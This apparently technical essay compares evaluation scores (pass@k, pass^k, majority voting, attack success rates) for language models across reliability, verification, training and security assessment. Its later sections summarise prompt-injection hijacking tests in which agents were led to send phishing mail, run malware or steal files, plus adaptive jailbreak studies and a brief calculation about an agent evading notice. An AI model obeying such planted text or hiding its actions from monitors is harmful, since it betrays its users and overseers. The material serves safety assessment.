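Pass^k, with k equal to the daily workload, is a poor score for an unattended service that handles many requests and can tolerate mistakes. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day. At a 5% failure rate it makes about 500 mistakes a day, and at 1% about 100. If each mistake costs $20 to fix, the lower failure rate saves about $8,000 a day. But pass^k measures the chance of a day with no mistakes, which is practically zero at both rates, so it doesn't show which system is better.

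The average daily loss is the failure rate times the number of daily requests times the average loss per failure. This holds even when failures are linked, because averages add up either way. Linked failures change how much the loss varies from day to day. A service that fails on 5% of requests every day and one that fails completely on one day in 20 have the same average loss, but only the second requires its operator to plan for losing a whole day's work.

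Many businesses can tolerate a limited number of mistakes. With a 5% failure rate and 50 independent requests a day, the chance of a day with no failures is 8%, but the chance of at most five failures is 96%. A team that has staff to deal with five complaints a day should use the second figure. Publishing the first without explaining that nobody needs a day with no failures could mislead readers.

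Failures also differ in severity. An agent that makes a $10 mistake on 5% of requests costs 50 cents per request on average, while one that makes a $5,000 mistake on 0.1% of requests costs $5. The second agent has higher pass@1 and pass^k, but its mistakes cost ten times as much per request. Rabanser and colleagues similarly calculate a safety score from the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average because an average could hide a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

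When a single failure could ruin the operator or kill someone, later successes can't make up for it, and the chance of avoiding every such failure becomes the right quantity again. Suppose each request has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster. At 10,000 requests a day, the chance of a year without one is about 3%. Repeated testing can't easily confirm a rate this low, because an evaluator would need about three million attempts without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million. The operator therefore has to rely on limits to what the system can do, such as a cap on payments, as well as on its score.

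### Misusers who cannot recognise success

ASR@k fits an attacker who can tell when they have succeeded, as someone breaking into a server usually can. A person who asks a model for dangerous technical advice may not know whether it is right, and acting on a wrong answer can be expensive.

Suppose a model answers such a question correctly 5% of the time, and the person accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they would accept 45 that are correct and 95 that are wrong, so the first answer they accept is correct only 32% of the time. Pass@50 is 92%, which leaves a generation-verification gap of 60 percentage points. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to automated attackers, which use a language model to judge whether each attempt worked and are therefore limited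 by the quality of that judge.

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, measured how much it helps a misuser to be able to check a model's answers. He trained models so that, if someone strips out their refusals, their answers to dangerous requests contain plausible errors. On one such model, a misuser who combined 64 answers to each request but could not check them would have obtained a fully correct result on 4% of requests. Being able to check half of the critical details raised this to 16%, and being able to check all of them raised it to 42%.

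People are often poor judges of such answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had people without biology expertise answer difficult biology questions with access to several language models. The models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but when they said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. On a test of molecular biology, they scored 25% with the models' help, while models working alone scored 49%, so they didn't reliably choose the correct answers that the models could give.

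A correct answer is also not enough when someone has to carry it out by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not significant.

Both studies used models from 2025, and a misuser's poor judgement gives less protection as models improve. If a model is right on 90% of attempts, pass@k can exceed pass@1 by at most ten percentage points, and a person who believes the first answer does nearly as well as someone with a perfect checker. An assessor who assumes that misusers can't choose between answers should therefore report pass@1 and watch it closely, rather than conclude that the risk is small.

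### Where product teams retry and assessors need consistency

A product team can use pass@k when its product makes several attempts and has reliable tests. Suppose a coding tool has a 50% chance of fixing a given fault on each attempt, makes four hidden attempts, and shows the user only a version that passes the tests. With perfect tests, it fixes the fault 94% of the time, using up to four times the computation of a single attempt. Real tests miss some errors, as the public tests in *SPoC* did, so the team should also measure how often the version the tool shows is correct, which can be no higher than pass@4.

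Safety assessors need pass^k whenever they examine a safeguard, because a model that should refuse, a monitor that should raise an alarm and an agent that should stop when told to all have to work every time. Princeton University quotes a line from NIST's draft guidance: "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". Assessors look at a model's best attempt to see how much harm it could help to cause, and at a safeguard's worst attempt to see whether it would prevent that harm.

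Some attacks also require every step to succeed. If an intrusion takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working, and any failure ends it, the attacker succeeds 35% of the time. If the attacker can recognise a failed step and make up to three independent attempts at it, each step works 99.9% of the time and the whole intrusion 99%. An assessor who measures only complete runs without retries would miss this difference. An attacker can't always retry after being noticed, however. An agent with a 95% chance of escaping notice on each of 50 actions would go unnoticed throughout only 8% of the time, so the assessor who used pass@50 for the break-in needs to calculate the chance that every action succeeds when assessing concealment.

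### Anthropic's rule and Brooker's objection

Anthropic's January 2026 guide recommends pass@k for tools where one success matters and pass^k for agents where consistency is essential. It also notes that the first attempt often matters most in coding, so pass@1 is the relevant score there. In the guide's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of trials has a 42% chance of passing three in a row. Over ten trials, it has an almost 100% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 6% chance of succeeding every time.

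The rule is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't specify who must be able to recognise a correct answer. Someone with a question about tax law also needs only one correct answer, but if they can't tell which of the k answers is correct, pass@k overstates how useful the system is to them.

The same logic underlies the guide's practice of moving tasks that an agent has mastered from capability tests into a regression suite. Anthropic doesn't assign a score to either kind of test, but the suite needs a pass rate close to 100% to avoid frequent false alarms. If a suite has 50 tasks and the agent passes each 95% of the time, at least one task fails in 92% of runs even when nothing has changed. At 99.9% per task, this happens in only 5% of runs. Moving tasks into the suite because of a high pass@k would make the problem worse, because a task with a 60% success rate has a pass@5 of 99% but a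 pass^5 of 8%.

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (January 2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, objects that pass@k makes weak agents look good. His example is a twenty-sided die that "passes" when it lands on one chosen number. It has a pass@25 of 72% and a pass@100 of 99.4%, but only 5% of rolls succeed. He argues that almost any system gets an impressive score at some fairly low k. But people who use agents regard one success in ten tries as a sign of a bad product. They also ask for work with several steps and are satisfied only when every step succeeds, so Brooker considers pass^k a much better measure.

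Brooker accepts pass@k where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and humans are out of the loop. In those cases, success rises rapidly as cost rises steadily. He concludes by recommending that pass@k be used rarely and justified each time.

His objection is convincing against a company that advertises pass@100 to customers who will make one attempt, but much weaker against a safety assessor. An attacker with a script that confirms each break-in has a reliable evaluator, and a hundred failures may do the attacker little harm and annoy nobody. The die would therefore be a serious security risk even though it would be useless as a product. The same reasoning applies to complex tasks, as long as success is easy to recognise.

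Pass^k can mislead in the opposite direction. An agent that succeeds on 99% of attempts has a pass^500 of less than 1%, so a critic who is free to choose k can make almost any agent look unreliable. To prevent this with either score, the evaluator should fix k before seeing the results and explain whose attempts k represents.

### Naming the score and keeping the data

Words such as "capability" and "reliability" don't identify a score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by trial and error, uses "reliability" for pass@1 and "capability" for pass@k. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) uses "capability" for success on a single attempt and "reliability" for consistent success across repeated attempts. A reader who sees a capability of 60% therefore needs to know which score it is and the value of k. NIST gives related advice about plain accuracy in its report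 AI 800-3, because one figure can describe either the particular questions in a test or the wider range of questions they represent.

*What Broke & Why* recommends choosing the score to suit the claim and never switching without telling the reader. Switching is tempting because extra training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64. A developer who chooses which score to publish after training can report progress either way.

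Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k can all be calculated from the same attempts, so a bank and a safety institute could each work out the score they need from a published count of successes for each task. To calculate losses, they would also need a record of how serious each failure was.

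## Experiments that score the same samples with and without a checker

Researchers who keep every attempt at a problem can score the same attempts in two ways. Pass@k gives the share of problems that a user with a perfect checker would solve, and maj@k gives the share that a user would solve by taking the most common answer. Because the attempts are the same, any difference between the two scores comes from how the user picks an answer. Most of these experiments use mathematics or programming problems, which researchers can check with reference answers or test suites.

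### Voting in place of a checker

When Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022, they compared it with a single answer generated at temperature zero. For each question, they took a vote among the final answers of 40 worked solutions. They did this ten times for each of four models and averaged the results. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The much smaller UL2 went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Gains were smaller on some other tests. On one set of common-sense questions, PaLM rose from 79.0% to 80.7%.

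The researchers' explanation is that correct solutions may take different routes but tend to reach the same answer, while wrong solutions tend to reach different answers. Voting can't help if the correct answer never appears. UL2 scored 0% on a puzzle that involved joining the last letters of four words, and still scored 0% with 40 votes.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K this way, about the same as with a plain vote. The model's probabilities could not replace a checker because they were similar for right and wrong solutions.

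### The widening gap in Large Language Monkeys

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 attempts per problem and compared pass@k, which they call coverage, with three ways of choosing an answer without a reference solution. The three methods were a plain majority vote, the highest score from a *reward model* (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores.

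On 128 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the most that any of the three selection methods improved was from 40.5% to 41.4%, and all three levelled off at around 100 attempts. A single correct answer among 10,000 is enough for pass@k but doesn't change which answer is most common. A weighted vote also levels off, but it can do so at a higher accuracy. *Inference Scaling Laws* proves that it does if the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average.

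*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalyses the same records and gives figures for smaller budgets. Together, the two papers show how much a model's score depends on how the user chooses among its answers.

| How the user gets an answer | MATH problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 27% |
| Majority vote over many attempts | about 43% |
| Perfect checker, 10 attempts | 61% |
| Perfect checker, 100 attempts | 82.9% |
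| Perfect checker, 10,000 attempts | 98.4% |

Within ten attempts, a perfect checker would find a correct answer to 61% of the 128 problems. If the model had the same 27% chance on every problem, the figure would be 96%. It is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Some users do have a checker. In Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, repeated attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct outperformed single attempts by GPT-4o, then a much stronger model. When test suites were the checker, a coding agent's success rate on real software problems rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

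For the software results, the same tests picked the winning attempt and graded it, so a fault in the tests would affect both steps unnoticed. Brown and colleagues looked for such faults and found that on 11.3% of the software problems, the tests gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same solution. Of the 122 competitive programming problems they checked, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. Pass@k can therefore be too high if a wrong program passes by chance, or too low if the tests reject a correct one.

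### Why the gap measures the value of a checker

In any set of k attempts at a problem, the correct answer can win the vote, appear but be outvoted, or be absent. A user who takes the vote solves only the problems where the correct answer wins, and maj@k is the share of these. A perfect checker would also recover the problems where the correct answer is outvoted, which raises the share to pass@k. Subtracting maj@k from pass@k therefore gives the share of problems that a perfect checker would add without any further attempts. In the four-task table earlier, the correct answer was outvoted only on task C.

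This difference is also the most a checker can add if it only chooses among the k attempts, because it can't help with problems where none of them has the correct answer.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured all three shares for newer models. They gave 150 questions from recent mathematics contests to three open reasoning models and took 16 responses to each. The correct answer won the vote 78.4% of the time and appeared somewhere among the responses 87.7% of the time. The outvoted share was therefore 9.3% and the absent share 12.3%. A perfect checker could have corrected only 43% of the wrong votes.

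If each solved problem is worth $10, a perfect checker for these models is worth at most 93 cents per problem to someone who already uses voting. It is worth more to someone who would otherwise accept a single attempt. In the Llama results above, a perfect checker with 100 attempts adds 56 percentage points to the single-attempt score, of which voting alone would add 16.

The gap can't exceed the share of problems that voting gets wrong, so its maximum shrinks as models improve. A gap of zero is ambiguous because it occurs both when voting solves every problem and when the model never produces a correct answer.

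Ma and Zhang also tried to close the gap without a reference answer. They had each model write eight programs to compute the answer, and replaced the majority answer if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answer wrong. Some of those corrections may have come from the absent group, since a program can produce an answer that no earlier response contained. Applying the same rule to eight more responses of ordinary reasoning changed the majority answer in only about one case in a thousand.

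Using a better model helped more than either method. With voting, the weakest of the three models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was 69.6% accurate, while the strongest, Qwen3-30B, was 84.2% accurate. Letting eight Qwen responses overrule the weaker model's vote raised accuracy by up to 14 points over the weaker model alone, but never beat a simple vote among those same eight responses. A product team without a checker should therefore try a stronger model before building a system to correct a weaker one.

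### More votes can lower accuracy

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge 500 factual claims by choosing among four verdicts, such as "supported" or "not enough evidence". As they increased the number of votes from 2 to 1,000, accuracy averaged over 1,000 runs first rose and then fell.

The rise came from claims where the model's most probable verdict was correct, and the fall came from claims where it was wrong. On one claim, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. A majority vote among 1,000 answers would almost never be right on this claim, although pass@10 is 98%.

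For a simplified test with two kinds of question and only two possible answers, Chen, Davis and colleagues give a formula for the best number of votes when accuracy rises and then falls:

k* ≈ 2 log[(a / (1 − a)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂)] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

Here a is the share of easier questions, p₁ is the success rate on them (above 50%), and p₂ is the success rate on the harder ones (below 50%). For the earlier example of accuracy that rises and then falls (a = 0.6, p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.3), the formula gives about six votes, and accuracy is in fact highest with either five or seven. A company that kept adding votes past that point would pay more for lower accuracy.

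Later experiments show more precisely when voting is enough. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares voting with a trained checker on questions where the attempts included both right and wrong answers. On GSM8K questions where most attempts were correct, voting chose correctly 99.7% of the time and the trained checker 92.7%. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the checker reduced selection errors from 24.7% with voting to 3.1% across all questions with both right and wrong attempts.

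Voting also works poorly when a question has several correct answers, because they split the vote. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) tests models on 126 problems about cause-and-effect diagrams, with up to 32 attempts at each. Some problems ask for a set of variables that meets a condition, and several sets may do so. For the models that had received extra training on such problems, the accuracy of voting levelled off after 16 attempts, while a program that checked each answer against the diagram kept finding more correct ones. The program's advantage was largest on the types of problem that often have several valid answers. In a sample of 21 answers that the program accepted, 11 differed from the answer listed in the test, and further checks confirmed that those 11 were valid. On such tasks, a large gap between pass@k and maj@k doesn't mean that the model favours a wrong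 answer.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied imperfect checkers in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They took at least 200 attempts per model at each HumanEval programming problem. A simulated user kept trying until a program passed the original tests, which served as the checker. The researchers then judged that program with a much larger, stricter set of tests.

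Some programs passed the original tests but failed the second set. One program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list, turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests did not reveal this error because they contained only whole numbers.

More attempts can't remove such errors, so the user's accuracy can't exceed the share of accepted programs that are correct. For several weaker models, this ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, and no number of retries with these tests would have matched it.

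Iyengar gives an exact formula for one task. Suppose the checker accepts a correct attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the user picks at random among the accepted attempts. The chance of ending up with a correct one after k attempts is:

(a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^k], where a = tp and s = tp + f(1 − p)

As k grows, this approaches the ceiling, a/s. If a checker accepts every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones, the user's chance of a correct result can never exceed 69% on a task with a 10% success rate, or 17% on a task with a 1% success rate. Imperfect checkers therefore fail most on hard tasks, where extra attempts also seem most valuable.

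The same effect explains why the best number of attempts can be limited even when attempts cost nothing. The user solves the easy problems early, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program one point, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program the user accepted, and gave nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of four points, the best budget was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to use the model at all. With low penalties, some models, including the Code Llama family, continued to benefit from many more attempts.

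Checkers can also miss a larger share of wrong answers as models improve. Iyengar found that only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the HumanEval tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs are more likely to be wrong when they come from weaker models. Both findings can be true because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. If the weak model were right on 10% of attempts and the strong one on 90%, and all correct programs passed, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, but only 3% of the strong model's. An evaluator who reuses a test suite for a new model still needs to measure the suite's error rate again.

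Many tasks have no tests, so developers often use another language model as the checker. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight such models on answers to 500 problems from MATH. A checker chosen at random accepted 93% of correct answers but also 51% of wrong ones. Asking several models gave little protection, since a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of one changed the user's success rate by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the models' mistakes overlapped less, and nine verdicts raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 attempts to choose from.

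A poor checker can be worse than no checker. In a test on real software problems, a coding agent's first attempt was correct 32.5% of the time. Rejecting attempts that a language model rated below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because some correct attempts were rejected and the user had no other attempts to use. The gap between pass@k and maj@k is therefore the most that a checker could add over majority voting, and measuring what a particular checker adds requires a test with a separate, stricter judge.

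### Pass@k as a boundary of reasoning

The results so far concern what a user can obtain, but researchers also use pass@k, with a large k, to assess what a model can do. In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) prefer it for this purpose because accuracy at temperature zero reflects only the model's most probable answers, and voting can miss a correct solution that the model produces less often.

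The best-known use of pass@k as such a boundary concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful solutions more probable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR. Pass@1 rose but pass@256 fell, which they took to mean that the models had become more efficient but could solve a narrower range of problems. They concluded that "all reasoning paths in the RLVR model are already present in the base model", meaning the model before RLVR.

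Both changes can happen together if training raises the success rate on problems the model solves fairly often and lowers it on problems it rarely solves. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 30% to 90% on one problem and falls from 2% to 0.01% on another. Its average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the first problem at least once both before and after training, but its chance of solving the second at least once falls from 99% to 3%.

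In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) looked for this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Zhou trained the model three times on competition mathematics and sampled 256 of its attempts at each test problem before and after training.

| Attempts (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% |
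| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% |

The final drop of 0.8 points is about as large as the standard deviation across the three training runs (0.7), so it is weak evidence of an overall loss. On an easier test, pass@256 rose slightly. Stronger evidence comes from 3,000 problems that Zhou sorted by the original model's success rate. Training lowered pass@256 by 39 points on the "boundary" problems, which the original model solved on fewer than 10% of attempts but had more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts.

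Zhou attributes the loss to how the training samples attempts. The model made eight attempts each time it trained on a problem. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all eight would fail 92% of the time, leaving no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems was making the model's output less varied, which could eliminate the rare correct solution before the training sampled it. Zhou changed the training to keep the model close to its original behaviour on problems where eight trial attempts by the original model had all failed. Pass@256 then rose to 73.0%, above its original level, and pass@1 rose to 29.0%.

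Two other papers also report gains at both low and high k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that finding problems at the edge of a model's ability and adding a teacher's guidance on them raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Xu and colleagues raised both accuracy and pass@k on mathematics tests by penalising wrong solutions more heavily than they rewarded right ones. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, although some training methods risk doing so.

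Pass@k can't establish a sharp "boundary" between the problems a model can solve and those it can't. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, but an evaluator with a budget of 10,000 attempts would almost certainly record a success. When a problem moves outside the boundary, the model may still be able to solve it, but less often. The practical effect of training also depends on the user. Zhou's training made almost no difference to someone with a perfect checker and 256 attempts, but it more than doubled the success rate for someone who makes one attempt.

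### Success by guessing

With enough samples, a model can succeed on pass@k by luck. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every possible text some probability, however small, would eventually solve every problem.

When a question has few possible answers, repeated guessing soon produces a correct one. On a four-option question, a random guesser has a 25% chance of being right on a single attempt, a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts, and a 99.0% chance in 16. A model that knows a little and succeeds 30% of the time has a pass@16 of 99.7%. The two are almost impossible to tell apart at k = 16, although their single-attempt scores differ by five points. Ma and Zhang similarly caution that having a correct answer among the responses means something different on GPQA, which has only four options per question.

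Numerical answers are harder to guess, but a model can still get them right by luck. Researchers often test models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Guessing at random 256 times gives a 23% chance of hitting the right answer. A model that can rule out most of those numbers would do much better, even if it couldn't solve the problem.

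*Large Language Monkeys* reports that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, had a pass@1 of 0.27% and a pass@10,000 of 57% on the MATH problems. On programming problems, every Pythia model scored zero even after 10,000 attempts. The researchers suggest that Pythia had seen too little code in training. Luck could also explain the contrast if many of the correct math answers were guesses, because a short number is much easier to hit by chance than a program that passes a set of tests.

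Reading the solutions is a more direct test. Brown and colleagues checked 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the listed answer to a GSM8K problem, and found sound reasoning in 96. Fifteen of the 105 were for problems that the model solved on no more than 10% of attempts. Of these, 11 were sound, one was not, and three belonged to a problem whose listed answer was wrong. The rare successes on these problems were therefore mostly real solutions, but this group covered only five problems and is weak evidence about Pythia or harder tests.

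An evaluator who wants to treat one success as evidence of an ability can calculate what random guessing would score with the same number of attempts, read the successful attempts, and rerun the task to see whether the success recurs. A valid proof in Lean or a confirmed break-in to a server needs much less of this checking, because random guessing almost never produces either.

### The case for average accuracy

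In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k gives unstable rankings of models when evaluators can run only a few attempts per problem. For example, on a 30-question test with eight attempts per question, one lucky success on a question that the model fails on the other seven attempts raises pass@8 by 3.3 points but pass@1 by only 0.4. An extra success on a question that the model has already solved also raises pass@1 by 0.4 points but leaves pass@8 unchanged.

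As an alternative to pass@k, Hariri and colleagues estimate the underlying success rate and report a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability, given the data and a starting assumption called a prior. If the prior makes every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, c successes in n attempts give an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes in ten attempts give 33%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 61%. Under this prior, the method ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. In simulations and on four sets of contest problems, including AIME, they found that these rankings stabilized after fewer attempts than pass@k rankings.

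This is a good reason to prefer average accuracy for a leaderboard, where readers want to know which model is usually better, but a weaker reason to drop pass@k altogether. Zhou's trained model was 15 points better than the original with one attempt and slightly worse with 256. A ranking by average accuracy, however stable, would not show that reversal.

The intervals are useful for both scores. If a model fails all eight attempts at a dangerous task, the same prior gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 34% for its success rate. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts could then be from 25% to almost 100%. The 25% figure depends heavily on the prior, which treats a success rate of exactly zero as practically impossible. An assessor needs more attempts or a better-supported prior, and should not report a pass@8 of zero as conclusive evidence that the model cannot do the task.

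### What each score supports

A high pass@k supports the claim that a model can produce correct solutions to that share of the problems within k attempts, provided the judge is sound and a guesser would score much lower. Only users with a near-perfect checker can expect to get correct answers at that rate. For example, a company could accurately say that Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached the listed answer to 98% of the MATH problems within 10,000 attempts. It could not tell customers that the model answers 98% of such problems correctly, since they would get about 43% right by majority voting and 27% by asking once.

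Maj@k supports a claim about use without a checker if the product takes a vote. As evidence of ability, a high maj@k is harder to dismiss as luck than a high pass@k, because random guesses rarely agree when many answers are possible. But a low maj@k doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. In Ma and Zhang's results, maj@k would have missed the 9% of questions on which the model produced the right answer but a wrong answer got more votes.

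Maj@k is also useful in safety assessments. Someone trying to misuse a model who can't tell whether an answer is right can still ask the same question 40 times and take the most common answer. For questions with short answers, pass@1 may underestimate what that person could obtain.

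## Experiments on attackers who can try again

In the mathematics and programming experiments, every attempt was a new answer to the same question. An attacker can also repeat the same request, or change it after each failure. The attack success rate therefore depends on whether and how the attacker changes the request, as well as on the number of attempts.

### CAISI's hijacking test

In *agent hijacking*, a form of *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in an email, file or website, and an AI agent that reads it carries out the attacker's task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how often this happened to agents running on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). CAISI tested the agents in AgentDojo, a public framework that simulates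 office, travel, messaging and banking software.

The test included five malicious tasks. The attacker wanted the agent to send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient, to download and run a malicious program, to pass on a login code, to send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day, or to steal and delete the user's five largest files and demand a ransom. On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

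If every attack had worked 57% of the time, 25 independent attempts would have raised the average to almost 100%, because the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion. The average reached only 80% because the agent resisted some attacks almost every time. For example, the average would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25 if four-fifths of the attacks worked 71% of the time and the rest never worked.

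Success rates differed widely between the five tasks, and so did the harm a success would cause. The malicious program had a high success rate and could enable further attacks. The theft of files had a low success rate but would do far more damage than the harmless email, even though the average weights the two equally. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately.

### Attacks designed for the target

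In a separate test, red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from CAISI and UK AISI developed new attacks for the same model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and measured success on the rest. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking software, which they had not been designed for.

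This result is a good test of the claim that pass@k, or ASR@k, sets an upper limit on misuse. At an average success rate of 11%, ten independent attempts with the existing attack would have succeeded at least once in at most 69% of scenarios, and in that many only if every scenario were equally vulnerable. The new attack reached 81% without repetition, so ASR@10 for the existing attack would have underestimated what a skilled attacker could do.

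In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who revise an attack after each failure. They collected malicious text from real websites and tried it on seven models acting as web-browsing agents, with 1,024 tasks for each model. If the original text failed, other AI models revised it and tried again, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table gives results for five of the seven models. The middle column gives the highest success rate that 64 independent repeats of the original text could have reached, calculated from its success rate on one attempt.

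| Model under attack | Original text, one attempt | Original text, 64 attempts (upper limit) | Revised text, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 85% | 93% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 31% | 95% |

Against GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, revised attacks succeeded more than twice as often as simple repetition could have. The evidence is less clear for Claude Sonnet 5, where revised attacks succeeded less often than the upper limit for repetition. Repetition would probably have fallen well short of that limit too, because tasks are rarely all equally vulnerable. Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Revised attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41% of tasks when the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, but on 8% when the attacker needed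 the agent to take an action that changed something.

An attack's success depends on the attacker's skill as well as the number of attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents attack Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, with the protections outside the model switched off. They report the share of scenarios in which the first k attempts all fail, which is the defender's version of pass^k. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios when any of three weaker Gemini models ran the attack. When another copy of Gemini 4 Argon ran it, the model withstood 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and the full budget of 320 in 66. The attack success rate within 150 attempts (ASR@150) was therefore 0% or 13%, depending on the attacker. The stronger attacker eventually succeeded in 34 scenarios, 21 of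 them after the 150th attempt, so a test that stopped there would have missed most of its successes.

Fixed attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who had large budgets and adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

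Persistent attackers don't always succeed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from systems with nine different sets of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was an output filter, ordinary program code that checks each response before the user sees it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those had been independent repeats of one attack, an evaluator could be 95% confident that the attack's success rate was below about one in 5,000. That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps changing the attack, so confidence in the filter has to depend partly on understanding how it works.

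ASR@k is an upper limit only for an attacker who makes at most k attempts with a fixed attack. Someone who can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one will obtain less than this, as Russinovich found for dangerous technical questions, while someone who learns from failures may obtain more. Assessors who need a cautious estimate should test the most capable adaptive attacker they can build, and treat the result as a minimum for anyone more capable.

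### Comparing attacks with different budgets

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate has no clear meaning without a *threat model*, which describes the attacker an evaluator has in mind. Their version specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might have, and what resources and access the attacker has. The threat model and the rule for combining attempts together define the estimand, the quantity a success rate estimates, so studies that differ in either one estimate different quantities. They liken comparing such rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with one treatment to three-year survival with another.

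In one of their examples, Huang and colleagues compared two ways to jailbreak a Llama 2 model. The newer method succeeded on 89% of requests and the older one on 31%. But the newer method could choose among 392 responses to each request, while the older one had only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. The extra responses alone could therefore have produced this gap, so the figures don't show which method is more effective.

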